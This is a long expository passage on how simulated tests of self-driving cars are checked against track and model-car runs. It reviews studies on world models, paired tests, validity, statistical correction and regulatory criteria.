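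The rebuilt street looks most accurate from where the recording car drove. If the simulated car changes lanes, it needs views that no camera recorded. *Apollo World* (2026) lists the resulting problems, including visual faults at new viewpoints and inserted objects that don't match their surroundings. Developers often use a second, generative model to clean up the picture. The result looks more plausible, but the new pixels are a guess about what was there. If a parked van hid a doorway in the recording, the model may fill the gap with a wall, so the test can't include a pedestrian stepping out of that doorway.

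Other vehicles raise the same difficulty, since the recording usually shows only some of their sides. *RECAST* (2026) generates a complete vehicle from a single view, after training on 600,000 images of about 20,000 real vehicles. The training reduced a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images from 9.8 to 8.0. This is evidence that the vehicles look more realistic, but not that a planner reacts to them as it would to real ones. *Cam2Sim* doesn't yet rebuild roadside elements or moving objects, so a car that leaves the recorded path may have a less obstructed view than it would on the actual street.

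A second approach generates the whole scene with a world model, a neural network that predicts what the car's sensors will register next, given what the car does. Waymo (2026) announced one that builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, and produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction, move other road users, or send the car along a route other than the recorded one. Waymo's examples include snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado, and an elephant on the road. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have registered.

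Waymo states that its model stays realistic on new routes where purely reconstructed scenes break down. Its announcement illustrates this with videos but gives no measurements. A scene can look convincing and still put a pedestrian at the wrong distance or give a wet road the wrong grip. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), *World-in-World*, a benchmark for such models, similarly found that visual quality is not the same as success at a task.

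A better test is whether software drives the same way in generated and recorded scenes. *WorldLens* (2025) includes a test that gives a planner a real video and a generated one and measures how far apart its two planned paths are. The test needs a real video, and a new route has none. Engineers could get one by driving the same street twice in different lanes. They would build the scene from the first drive, simulate the second route, and compare the results with the second recording. This checks the appearance of the street, but the traffic will have changed between the two drives.

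For generated traffic, the best available evidence is agreement with physical tests. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that six versions of a driving program ranked in the same order in Xiaomi's learned simulator as in a real vehicle, both for hazardous lane changes and for late braking, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.84 in magnitude. With only six versions, however, the true correlation for lane changes could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.99. All six were also versions of one company's program, so the simulator might rank a different program wrongly.

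An engineer also can't convert generated rare events into a crash rate, because importance sampling needs P(*x*), the probability of a run in ordinary traffic, and nobody knows how often a car meets an elephant or a tornado, or how often the elephant then behaves as the model predicts. She can still use such a run to find a fault, but a thousand runs in which the car avoids an elephant don't make her estimate of the crash rate in ordinary driving any more accurate.

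## Checking simulated results against a physical vehicle

Simulators can agree with each other and all be wrong, so an engineer has to check their results against runs of a physical vehicle. Because track time is expensive, she may have only a few dozen physical runs to compare with thousands of simulated ones.

### Paired tests and their four outcomes

In a paired test, an engineer runs one scenario in the simulator and again with a physical vehicle, then compares the verdicts. Both runs need the same version of the driving software, the same scenario and the same rule for passing. Otherwise the verdicts may differ for reasons unrelated to the simulator. Each pair ends in one of four ways:

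| | Physical vehicle passes | Physical vehicle fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulation passes** | Agreement | False confidence |
| **Simulation fails** | False alarm | Agreement |

Researchers can calculate the rate of false confidence as a share of simulated passes or as a share of physical failures, and the two results can be very different. Suppose that of 100 scenarios, 90 pass in both settings, 5 fail in both, and 5 pass only in simulation. Then about 5% of the simulated passes are wrong (5 of 95), but the simulator has missed half of the physical failures (5 of 10).

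Matching the scenario is the hardest part, because people and machines on a track never follow the script exactly. In *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving*, Fei, Andersson and Tingberg (2024) describe how Volvo Cars handled this. Engineers ran the same driving software in a simulator and in a car on the AstaZero test track, where a soft dummy car on a low driverless platform played the other vehicle. In one scenario, the dummy cut in at 20 km/h as the test car approached at 30 km/h. The engineers ran each scenario five times and lined up the recordings by the distance between the two vehicles. They then changed the simulated scenario to use the actual speeds and movements from the track, so that they would not mistake a late move by the dummy for a simulator error.

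For some scenarios, they also matched the simulated sensor's range to the range the car had achieved on the track. The comparison can then test how the software brakes after detecting an obstacle, but not whether the simulator predicts when the software will detect it. An engineer should copy the other vehicle's movements and the car's starting speed from the track, and let the simulator compute everything the car does in response.

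### A full-size car and a pedestrian dummy

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues repeated simulated tests on a full-size track, GoMentum Station in California, which they had copied into a simulator from lidar scans and photographs. They used a Lincoln running Apollo 3.5, a January 2019 release of an open-source driving system, so the results are weak evidence about current software. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian walks into the road, hesitates and walks on.

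The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before stopping, and how long she hesitated. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% were unsafe. They chose seven tests for the track and ran each several times with a dummy:

| Simulated result | Tests | Track runs | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
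|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Fremont and colleagues report that 62.5% of the unsafe simulation results and 93.3% of the safe ones also occurred on the track. Because there were so few runs, the 95% interval for the unsafe results is about 24% to 91%, and the share of simulated passes that fail on the track could be as high as 32%. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they count repeated runs of one test as separate tests.

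The 93.3% is less reassuring when applied to all 1,294 simulated tests. About 26 of them failed in simulation, and if 62.5% of those would be unsafe on the track, that makes 16 unsafe tests. If one in 15 of the 1,268 that passed would also be unsafe, that adds about 85. This estimate is too high, because most of the safe track runs came from tests chosen for being close to failures. Still, when most tests pass, a simulator with a small error rate among the passes can miss more failures than it finds, so an engineer should spend some track time on scenarios that passed.

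The verdicts also leave out a lot of variation. One test had a minimum distance of 4.8 metres in simulation and between 3.4 and 14.4 metres in five track runs. Some of this variation arose because a tester had to start the dummy by hand after a countdown. To remove that effect, Fremont and colleagues measured how the dummy had actually moved in four track runs and simulated each run five times with those values. On a measure that combines differences in position and timing, the simulated paths differed from the track path by 0.9 to 1.4 on average, and from one another by only 0.2 to 0.4. Random variation between simulated runs therefore explains only part of the gap. The researchers suspect that the simulator didn't properly model the slight uphill slope, because the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one.

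The rule for passing is also imperfect. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its side is 0.95 metres from it, so a pedestrian at the 2.5-metre limit, which is measured from the centre, could be 40 centimetres from the bumper or about 1.5 metres from the door. This is a problem of construct validity, because the same measured distance can involve very different levels of danger.

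Track logs can show why a car failed. In four of the six unsafe runs, Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and passing her. In another, it predicted that she would walk around the car. In the only collision, it had failed to detect her for at least a second.

### Absolute and relative validity

Researchers who put human drivers in simulators have faced the same question for decades. Blaauw (1982), in *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car*, had inexperienced and experienced drivers follow a straight road in a fixed simulator and in a car fitted with measuring equipment. He judged the simulator by two standards. Absolute validity requires the simulator to give the same values as the road (the same *Y*, in the notation used earlier), while relative validity requires only that a change in conditions have the same effect in both (the same Δ).

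Blaauw found good absolute and relative validity for speed control. For steering, he found only relative validity, which he attributed to drivers' reduced perception of sideways movement in a fixed simulator, where they can't feel it. The simulator also separated experienced from inexperienced drivers more sharply than the road did. An effect measured in a simulator can therefore have the right direction but the wrong size.

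*Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance* gives numbers for both standards. Researchers gave drivers a placebo or one of two doses of dronabinol, a form of THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis:

| Measure | Setting | Placebo | 10 mg | 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving within the lane (cm) | Road | 19.6 | 21.0 | 22.1 |
| | Simulator | 20.3 | 21.1 | 23.3 |
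| Delay in reacting to the car ahead (s) | Road | 2.75 | 3.70 | 3.20 |
| | Simulator | 2.29 | 2.41 | 2.73 |

For weaving, the simulator did well on both absolute and relative validity. The values were close to those on the road, and the higher dose added 2.5 centimetres on the road and 3.0 in the simulator. For reaction delay, the simulator lacked absolute validity because drivers reacted significantly faster in it. The evidence on relative validity was mixed. The lower dose added 0.95 seconds on the road but only 0.12 in the simulator, but the study's test for whether the drug's effect differed between the two settings was not significant (*p* = 0.40).

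*Beyond Basics*, an article on validating driving simulators, defines absolute validity as the absence of statistical differences between the simulator and the road. Under that definition, testing fewer people makes a simulator more likely to count as valid, because a small sample can miss a real difference. The analysis of reaction delay included only about a dozen drivers, too few to rule out a large difference. It would be better to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and then check that the confidence interval excludes differences of that size.

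For an ADS, testing relative validity means running at least two versions of the software both in simulation and in a physical vehicle. Suppose a new version cuts failures from 20% to 12% in simulation and from 30% to 24% on the track. The new version is better in both, but the improvement is larger in simulation, at 8 points (40% of failures) compared with 6 points (20%) on the track. Xiaomi's ranking of six software versions was the same in its learned simulator and in a real vehicle, which is evidence of relative validity only.

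### A model car and its simulated copy

Few university researchers can afford a test track, so some use model cars. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used the Donkey Car in *Mind the Gap!*. This is the one-sixteenth-scale car whose digital twin was later used in the experiment with digital siblings. The car drove at up to 1.4 m/s on an indoor track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with four bends and no traffic. The researchers built a copy of the track in the simulator from a photograph and matched the simulated camera's settings and height to those of the real one.

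Stocco and colleagues tested three lane-keeping networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. They trained each network twice, once on 30 laps in the simulator and once on 30 laps with the physical car, so the simulated and physical cars ran different trained networks of the same design. Some of the differences between the two settings may therefore come from the training rather than from inaccuracies in the simulator.

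The physical car had no sensor for its position in the lane, so the researchers trained another network to estimate it from camera images. For training, they generated images in the simulator, where the position is known, and used a further network to make them look like photographs. The estimates were wrong by 2.3 centimetres on average, or 4% of the track's width. They measured this error with the car placed by hand at known positions, so it may be larger when the car is moving.

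Each network first drove 50 undisturbed laps in its own setting without leaving the track. The distributions of steering angles didn't differ significantly between simulation and reality for any network. The distributions of lane position differed for all three, by a negligible amount for Epoch and a large one for Chauffeur, and the physical car's path was more jagged. Similar distributions of steering angles can produce different paths because they don't record the order of the angles. A car that steers left and then right can have the same distribution as one that steers right and then left, but end up somewhere else. The physical car also responds with a delay that the simulator leaves out. Stocco and colleagues point out that if they had measured only steering, they would have wrongly concluded that behaviour transfers well.

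They then disturbed the camera images while the cars drove, in 642 runs of one lap each. Of these, 570 used 19 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and low contrast, at five strengths. The other 72 used adversarial attacks, which are small patterns computed to make a network steer the wrong way. A lap scored 0 if the car stayed on the track. It scored higher if the car left the track briefly, and up to 15 if the car left the track early and never returned. Comparing the scores of each simulated lap and its physical counterpart gives these results:

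| Disturbance | Pairs | Same severity | Worse on the physical car | Worse in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image corruption | 285 | 165 (58%) | 76 (27%) | 44 (15%) |
| Adversarial attack | 36 | 20 (56%) | 0 | 16 (44%) |

Agreement is much higher when results are scored only as pass or fail. Based on the other counts in the paper, about 61 image-corruption pairs passed both in simulation and on the physical car, and 181 failed in both, which together make up 85% of all pairs. Another 25 passed only in simulation (false confidence, about 29% of simulated passes), and 18 passed only on the physical car (false alarms, about 9% of simulated failures). These counts may be off by one or two because the paper gives the number of simulated passes as 86 in one place and 88 in another.

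Fremont and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with 7% false confidence and 38% false alarms. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. Stocco and colleagues increased the image corruption until about 70% of laps failed. When an image is bad enough, a car fails whether it is simulated or physical, so false alarms are rare. Fremont and colleagues took their unsafe tests from a small region of failures, where a slight change in the dummy's timing could turn a failure into a pass.

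Each car drove only one lap under each disturbance, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 120 mismatches in severity came from the simulator and how many from ordinary variation between runs. The fog was a filter applied to the images, so the results don't show how either car would drive in real fog.

Stocco and colleagues conclude that engineers can test adversarial attacks in simulation alone, because no attack did more harm to the physical car than to the simulated one. However, in 12 of the 36 pairs of simulated and physical results, DAVE-2 had the maximum severity in both settings. The physical car could not have done worse in those pairs, so they do not support the conclusion.

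### Choosing which simulated passes to repeat

The researchers also looked for a way to skip physical tests that the car would pass. While a simulated car drove, they ran each image through its network 64 times, with a random part of the network switched off each time, and measured how much the steering predictions varied. High variation suggests that the network is uncertain. They then considered repeating only the simulated passes with above-median uncertainty:

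| 86 simulated passes | Physical car passes | Physical car fails |
|---|---|---|
| High uncertainty: repeat | 21 | 21 |
| Low uncertainty: skip | 40 | 4 |

Stocco and colleagues describe the method's drawback as just 5% missed failures, or 4 of all 86 tests, but 61 of those tests had no failure to miss. All four missed failures were among the 21 tests in which the physical car left the track for good, so the method missed 19% of the most serious failures.

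Using uncertainty to choose which tests to skip is still much better than choosing at random, since skipping 44 of the 86 tests at random would miss about 13 of the 25 failures. However, uncertainty was the only one of the three signals tried that worked, so the result needs confirming on new tests. The time saved also seems to be smaller than the reported figure of almost 13 hours, because 44 tests at the stated five minutes each take less than four hours.

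### Errors on single images and failures on the track

In 2020, Haq and colleagues used PreScan to test whether steering errors on single images predict failures, which would let engineers avoid many drives. They found that networks often left the lane even though their average steering error on recorded images was acceptable. They concluded that tests on single images are too optimistic because they don't capture how errors build up.

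Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated this study and added the physical Donkey Car. They objected to three parts of the original design:

- Haq and colleagues had paired real and simulated scenes by whether the network predicted similar steering angles for them. This builds some of the similarity into the comparison, since the angles are also what the study measures. Stocco and colleagues instead used a network that translates images from one setting to the other.
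- The correct steering angles came from an autopilot that had followed a different path, so they didn't apply to the images the network saw. The replication used the angle from the most similar image in the training data.
- The original study averaged errors over a whole drive, which hides a short burst of large errors just before the car leaves the lane. Stocco and colleagues looked only at the images just before each failure.

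With these changes, steering errors on single images agreed well with failures, both in simulation and on the physical car. The disagreement that Haq and colleagues had attributed to the kind of test came largely from how they measured it, which is a problem of internal validity.

The replication is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them, because a researcher can identify the images just before a failure only after driving the car and finding out when it failed.

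### Replacing parts of the simulation with physical parts

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared four set-ups with different mixtures of simulated and physical parts:

- **Software-in-the-loop:** everything except the driving software is simulated.
- **Vehicle-in-the-loop:** a physical car moves around a room, but the software receives simulated sensor data for the car's current position.
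- **Mixed reality:** a physical car uses its own sensors, and a program adds virtual objects to their data.
- **Physical test:** nothing is simulated.

The vehicle was again a Donkey Car, now with a camera and a depth sensor, and a motion-capture system tracked it. One driving system was a DAVE-2 network trained on real camera images. The other was modular, with separate programs for detecting obstacles by lidar, planning a path and steering. Both had to stay in the lane and avoid two obstacles. The figures below are failed runs:

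| System and course | Physical | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
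| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

Full simulation predicted camera-system failures on the hard course that didn't happen on the physical vehicle, and it overstated the system's performance in the unfamiliar room. Because a simulator can be too harsh in one test and too lenient in another for the same software, an engineer can't correct its results by always adding or always subtracting a margin. The software passed the easy course in every set-up, so that course can't show which set-up is more accurate.

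To find out why the lidar system had failed on the hard course, the researchers bypassed detection and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The physical car then passed all eight runs, and the gap between its path and the simulated one fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25. The physical car's failures therefore came from obstacle detection, which the simulator had made too easy.

The simulated car did not move accurately either. Given the same throttle commands, it travelled 30% further than the physical car, and its turning circle in left turns was 45% too tight. The software kept correcting the car's course, which reduced the effect of these errors. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing almost eliminated the movement errors because it uses the physical car. On the hard course, it didn't help the camera system, which still received simulated images.

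Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend mixed reality as a compromise between realism and convenience, and it matched the physical result in all six rows. Close agreement was to be expected, though, because only a few objects in a mixed-reality scene are virtual. The samples are also small. If the lidar system had been equally likely to fail in simulation and physically, a split as uneven as 4 failures of 8 against 0 of 8 would still arise by chance about one time in 13. The clearest result is for the camera system, which failed five times out of five in simulation and never on the physical car. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

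### What a small car shows about a large one

A model car is physical, but like a simulator, it leaves out some aspects of a full-size car. Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that physical tests with scaled cars do not by themselves establish that the results transfer to full-size vehicles.

Some of the difference comes from the model car's scale. A camera that takes 21 images a second sends one every 48 milliseconds. At 1.4 m/s, the model car travels almost a quarter of its own length between images, as a full-size car does at about 80 km/h. But if both cars brake at 7 m/s², the model car stops in 14 centimetres, half its length, while a full-size car needs about eight car lengths to stop from 80 km/h. It would stop in half its length only from 20 km/h. So no single speed of the full-size car corresponds to the model car's 1.4 m/s, and a test with realistic delays will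 have unrealistic braking distances.

*Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles and Robot Swarms* (2025) lists other things that change with size, including perception, how a vehicle works out its position, and how its motors and steering respond. On real roads, grip, road surface and load also vary. One proposed remedy is a program that translates control commands so that the small vehicle moves more like a large one. Mokhtarian, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared 23 small-scale test sites and called the move to full size an open challenge.

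The model-car studies still show that a careful digital copy doesn't guarantee matching results, and their procedure for tracing a failure to detection or to movement works on vehicles of any size. But the 58% agreement in severity comes from one indoor track, three networks and one set of image filters, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for a full-size car in traffic. Testing whether the Donkey Car accurately represents full-size vehicles would take the same paired experiment at both sizes. Stocco and colleagues argue that other researchers also use it as a stand-in, but common use isn't evidence of accuracy.

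### Correcting many simulated runs with a few physical ones

Paired tests can do more than grade a simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use them to correct simulated results, with a statistical method called control variates. Suppose an engineer wants to know how close her car comes to other vehicles on average. She has *n* scenes with both a physical result *F* and a simulated result *G*, and *k* further scenes with only a simulated result *G*′. The estimate is

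μ̂ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*F*ᵢ − β*G*ᵢ) + (1/*k*) Σⱼ β*G*′ⱼ

where β sets how much weight the simulator gets.

In an invented example, the closest distance averages 3.0 metres in 100 physical runs, 3.4 metres in simulations of the same 100 scenes, and 3.2 metres in simulations of 900 other scenes. The simulator overestimates the distance, but the 0.2-metre difference between its two averages indicates that the 100 scenes were a little easier than usual. With β = 0.81, the estimate becomes 3.0 − 0.81 × 3.4 + 0.81 × 3.2 = 2.84 metres. If the simulator overestimated every distance by another metre, both simulated averages would rise by a metre and the estimate would stay the same.

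The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the physical and simulated results across scenes. With the best choice of β, which is *k*/(*k* + *n*) × Cov(*G*, *F*)/Var(*G*), the variance of the estimate is

Var(μ̂) = (1 − ρ² · *k*/(*k* + *n*)) · Var(*F*)/*n*

Without the simulator, it would be Var(*F*)/*n*. In the example, ρ = 0.9 and both results vary equally, so β = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the variance falls by a factor of 1 − 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.27. The 100 physical runs are then as informative as 369 without the simulator. Other correlations give these values:

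| Correlation ρ | Physical runs that 100 paired and 900 simulated runs are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 129 |
| 0.7 | 179 |
| 0.9 | 369 |
| 0.99 | 848 |

A moderately accurate simulator helps little, however many simulated runs are added. If the correlation between simulated and physical results is ρ = 0.9, 100 physical runs combined with unlimited simulation give at most the precision of 526 physical runs alone.

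Luo and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, combined physical and simulated results for recorded drives through intersections. They had 138 scenes with both kinds of result and 781 with only simulated ones. Adding the simulated results changed the estimated average distance to the nearest vehicle from 10.6 to 9.6 metres and cut the estimate's variance by 82.9%. They would have needed 807 scenes to get the same precision from physical driving alone.

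The correlation in this case was very high, at 0.995, probably in part because the simulator rebuilt the same drives it was compared with. A crowded intersection gives short distances in both settings and an empty one gives long distances in both, even if the simulator is poor at predicting how the software reacts. Such a correlation is useful for estimating an average, but it doesn't show that the simulator can predict the effect of a software change.

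Simulated runs add little when their results correlate weakly with physical ones, as in a test with a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues compared how closely the robot followed speed commands in 200 physical runs and in simulation, and found a correlation of 0.07. Adding 400 simulated runs reduced the variance of the estimate by only 0.3%. They then used some of the paired runs to train a network that predicts the physical result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to about 0.6, but the pairs used for training could not also go into the estimate, and the variance was only 6% lower than with physical runs alone. Luo and colleagues equate this gain with 38% more physical tests, but by the variance formula it is worth about 6% more.

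The method needs physical and simulated runs of the same scenes, and existing pairs no longer apply when the software changes. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to predict physical results from data that can include drives with earlier software, drives in other cities and simulations. The engineer averages the network's predictions over many scenes from the roads she cares about, then subtracts its average error on a set of physical tests. If the network predicts a metre too much on average, she subtracts a metre. The correction works only if those tests were kept out of the training data. The method reduced variance by up to 38.4%, so at best 100 physical tests gave as precise an estimate as about 160 would have given alone. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies the same kind of correction to robots that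 handle objects.

All these estimates require the scenes to be a representative sample of the driving in question. Luo and colleagues acknowledge in *Sim2Val* that test teams prefer to record interesting situations. If the 900 extra scenes contain a higher proportion of dangerous encounters than the 100 paired ones, the formula will overestimate how close the car comes to other vehicles.

The method also estimates averages, so it gives little help with rare failures. Suppose none of the 100 physical runs ends in a collision, while 30 of the 900 extra simulated runs do. The physical result is zero every time, so it has no correlation with the simulated one. The best β is therefore zero, and the formula returns a collision rate of zero, whatever happened in the simulator. An engineer concerned about collisions should reserve some track time for the scenarios that looked most dangerous in simulation,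 and leave those runs out of the average.

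## Judging a finished study

Someone who has to judge a finished simulator study, such as a reviewer, a regulator or an engineer at another company, often has only the published paper. She can still work through it in a fixed order:

1. What exactly do the researchers claim?
2. Does the quantity they measured fit that claim?
3. What did they hold fixed, and what changed along with the factor they studied?
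4. How often did they repeat each test?
5. In how many simulators did they run it, and what do those simulators have in common?
6. Which conditions did they cover, and how common are those conditions on the road?
7. Did they check the results against a physical vehicle, and which one?

The claim comes first because it determines how much the other answers matter. It also determines how simple the test scene can be. A poor answer rarely makes a study worthless and more often means narrowing the claim, for example from "the new software is safer" to "the new software left its lane less often on these 40 roads in BeamNG".

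The measure comes second because nothing later can make up for a bad one. For example, a car that never moves passes a test that only requires it to avoid collisions. Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues (2019) prevent this in *Paracosm*, a framework for programming test scenes, by also requiring the car to travel a minimum distance.

They also offer a way to describe which conditions a study covered. A scene with ten features, each with two settings, has 1,024 possible combinations. By their formula, 31 random tests have at least a 95% chance of including every pair of settings, such as rain with darkness or a bend with a parked van. This figure is useful to an assessor, but it covers only the features the tester listed, so leaving out an important feature doesn't lower it. Each pair also appears in only about eight of the 31 tests, which is too few to estimate a failure rate.

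### A measure at odds with human judgement

In many lane-keeping studies, a test fails only if the car leaves its lane. SDC-Scissor, the test-selection tool by Birchler and colleagues, is trained on this label. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) studied whether people judge drives the same way. They asked 50 participants to rate the safety of simulated drives from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). Participants watched on a screen, then through a virtual-reality headset from outside the car, and then from the driver's seat. They did this first in BeamNG and then in CARLA. Each time, they rated one drive without obstacles and one with obstacles.

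Participants rated drives as safer when the car stayed in its lane, so the rule that a car fails if it leaves its lane reflects something people care about. But when the car left its lane, they rated the drive as far less safe if there were obstacles (*p* < 0.001), while the rule counts both drives as the same failure. One participant thought a car that ended up off the road had driven well because "there was no object it bumped into". The rule can also pass a dangerous drive. A car that runs a red light in CARLA and one that ignores a speed bump at 50 km/h in BeamNG both pass because they stay in their lanes.

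The third question on the list reveals a weakness in this study. The drive with obstacles was a separate test case that always came after the drive without them, so the road and the order changed along with the obstacles. Participants felt safer (*p* = 0.013) in a further CARLA round, in which they could control the car's speed with a keyboard, but this round, too, always came after the others.

Human ratings aren't a perfect measure of danger either. Control over the speed may reassure a passenger more than it protects her. The participants came mainly from academic computer science, and those aged 18 to 30 rated the simulators as 17% more realistic than older participants did. Of the 141 labels the researchers attached to comments about realism, 46 concerned how the surroundings and objects looked and 27 how things moved. People notice a badly drawn tree more easily than brakes that are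 10% too strong. Ratings are the right measure for a claim about whether passengers will trust a car, but for a claim about injuries, the speed at impact would be better than the ratings or the lane rule.

### What papers admit under "threats to validity"

Most empirical papers in software engineering have a section on threats to validity, in which the researchers list what could be wrong with their conclusions. It is a natural place for an assessor to start, but she can't rely on its headings, because researchers file the same worry in different places:

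| Worry | Heading in the paper | Heading that fits the definitions of Shadish and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lane departure is the only measure | External validity (Birchler and colleagues) | Construct validity |
| Results vary between identical runs | Construct validity (Sorokin and colleagues, for SimFusion) | Statistical conclusion validity |
| Different maps in two simulators may affect how safe and realistic a drive seems | Internal validity (Birchler and colleagues) | Internal validity when comparing the simulators |
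| Results may depend on the chosen scenarios | External validity (Sorokin and colleagues) | External validity |

The last two rows show how the realism of a scene can affect either internal or external validity. Suppose two simulators use different maps. The maps are a confounder if a researcher wants to know which simulator people find more realistic, but they limit how far she can generalise if she wants to know whether a result holds on other roads.

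Misclassifying a threat to validity matters when it suggests the wrong remedy. Researchers usually address threats to external validity by adding simulators, participants or scenarios. Those additions would not help with a rule that treats an empty verge and a concrete post alike, because the researchers would need a second measure.

Many threats-to-validity sections are also thin. Lago, Runeson and colleagues (2024), in *Threats to Validity in Software Engineering*, read 91 papers that had won a distinguished-paper award at the field's main conference between 2014 and 2023. Twenty discussed threats specific to their own study in depth, 51 had a mostly general discussion, and 20 had none. Only 8 papers brought up threats while describing the study's design, when there would still have been time to address them, and only 2 discussed a trade-off between threats. The papers from 2019 to 2023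 were no better than the earlier ones. After practising on three papers together, four researchers each classified a quarter of the sample, so the line between "in depth" and "shallow" depends partly on individual judgement. Award winners are supposed to be the best papers, so the average paper may well be worse.

Robillard, Arya and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating Study Design Trade-offs in Software Engineering*, think the format is part of the problem. They complain that researchers copy stock phrases, such as the remark that a small sample limits generalisation, which is true of every small sample. They add that researchers play down the consequences of their choices for fear of criticism and rarely explain why they accepted a limitation. They propose describing each major design decision in five parts: the decision, the alternatives, the considerations for and against each, the reason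 for the choice, and its implications for the results.

Here is how that might look for an engineer who has computer time for 320 runs to compare two versions of a driving program. A stock threats section would state that the number of scenarios limits external validity. A trade-off section would go more like this:

- **Decision:** how to divide the 320 runs.
- **Alternatives:** 8 scenarios with 20 runs of each version, or 80 scenarios with 2 runs of each.
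- **Considerations:** 80 scenarios give a more precise estimate of the average change, as calculated earlier. But two runs can't show whether a particular scenario fails occasionally.
- **Reason:** the claim concerns the average change, so she chose 80 scenarios.
- **Implications:** she can't say which scenarios became safer.

An assessor learns much more from this format. It takes up to a page per major decision, by the researchers' own estimate, and a researcher can still invent her reasons afterwards. Lago and colleagues also ask reviewers not to punish authors for being honest about limitations. Without that, I suspect neither format would change much, since a frank author would only be giving reviewers reasons to reject the paper.

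### What 235 studies of the reality gap measured

The 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows how often published studies answer the last question on the list. They found 4,195 peer-reviewed publications in English since 2018 and kept 235 studies that measure the reality gap or try to reduce it. Of these, 222 (94%) report some kind of evaluation, but three of those evaluations do little more than demonstrate that something runs. Counting these three, 16 studies lack a substantive evaluation, and 15 of the 16 propose a way of reducing the gap. Only 132 of the 235 compare simulated results directly with matching real ones.

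The measures fall into four main families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Sensor data is the most common, appearing in 107 studies, while safety outcomes appear in 34. Only 8 studies report how often a test passed or failed or how often a human had to take over. Of the 61 studies that use more than one family, only 3 use all four.

Even a study with all four may not show that a simulator error changes a verdict. Suppose a car drives towards a pedestrian dummy at 20 m/s, and its software takes half a second to react. The researchers measure these differences:

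| | Simulator | Track |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects the dummy at | 48 m | 42 m |
| Car brakes at | 7 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Distance needed to stop | 39 m | 50 m |
| Result | Stops in time | Hits the dummy |

The car's weaker braking on the track caused the collision, although the simulator's camera images also made the dummy too easy to detect. A car that detects the dummy at 42 metres and brakes at 7 m/s² stops in time, while one that detects it at 48 metres and brakes at 5 m/s² hits it. Researchers who have measured sensing, motion and the outcome might still blame the camera images, and they can identify the cause only by putting the track's values into the simulator one at a time. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend such controlled changes and ask for benchmarks of paired simulated and physical runs that report all four combinations of pass and fail.

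Other researchers often can't do this work for them, because 188 of the 235 studies (80%) release no code, data or other material. Two release both code and data. The survey covers only peer-reviewed papers, so it leaves out most of what companies do internally.

### How companies and regulators decide that evidence is enough

*In the Driver's Seat* reports hour-long interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. None described a universal threshold for how much testing is enough. They combined their own experience with requirements fixed before a test campaign, coverage figures, mileage targets and certification results. Some admitted that time and money also affect how much they test.

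The people interviewed judged a simulator by its purpose. One that is good enough for testing how a car plans its path may be useless for testing whether the car detects a pedestrian in shadow. One practitioner warned that a neural network can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for the vehicle's computer. An assessor should therefore ask whether a study simulated the converted network or the original, even if both have the same version number. The interviews can't show how common any of these practices are. The interviewers found seven of the nine people through existing contacts and relied on what people told them without inspecting any tests.

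Regulators face the same decision when a manufacturer submits simulations as evidence. The UN's guidelines on its New Assessment/Test Method for automated driving and the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) both look at five properties of the simulation tools:

- **Capability:** what the tools can simulate, and the risks of relying on them.
- **Accuracy:** how well they reproduce measured data.
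- **Correctness:** how sound their code and data are.
- **Usability:** what training and experience their users need.
- **Fitness for purpose:** how well they suit the assessment and the operational design domain.

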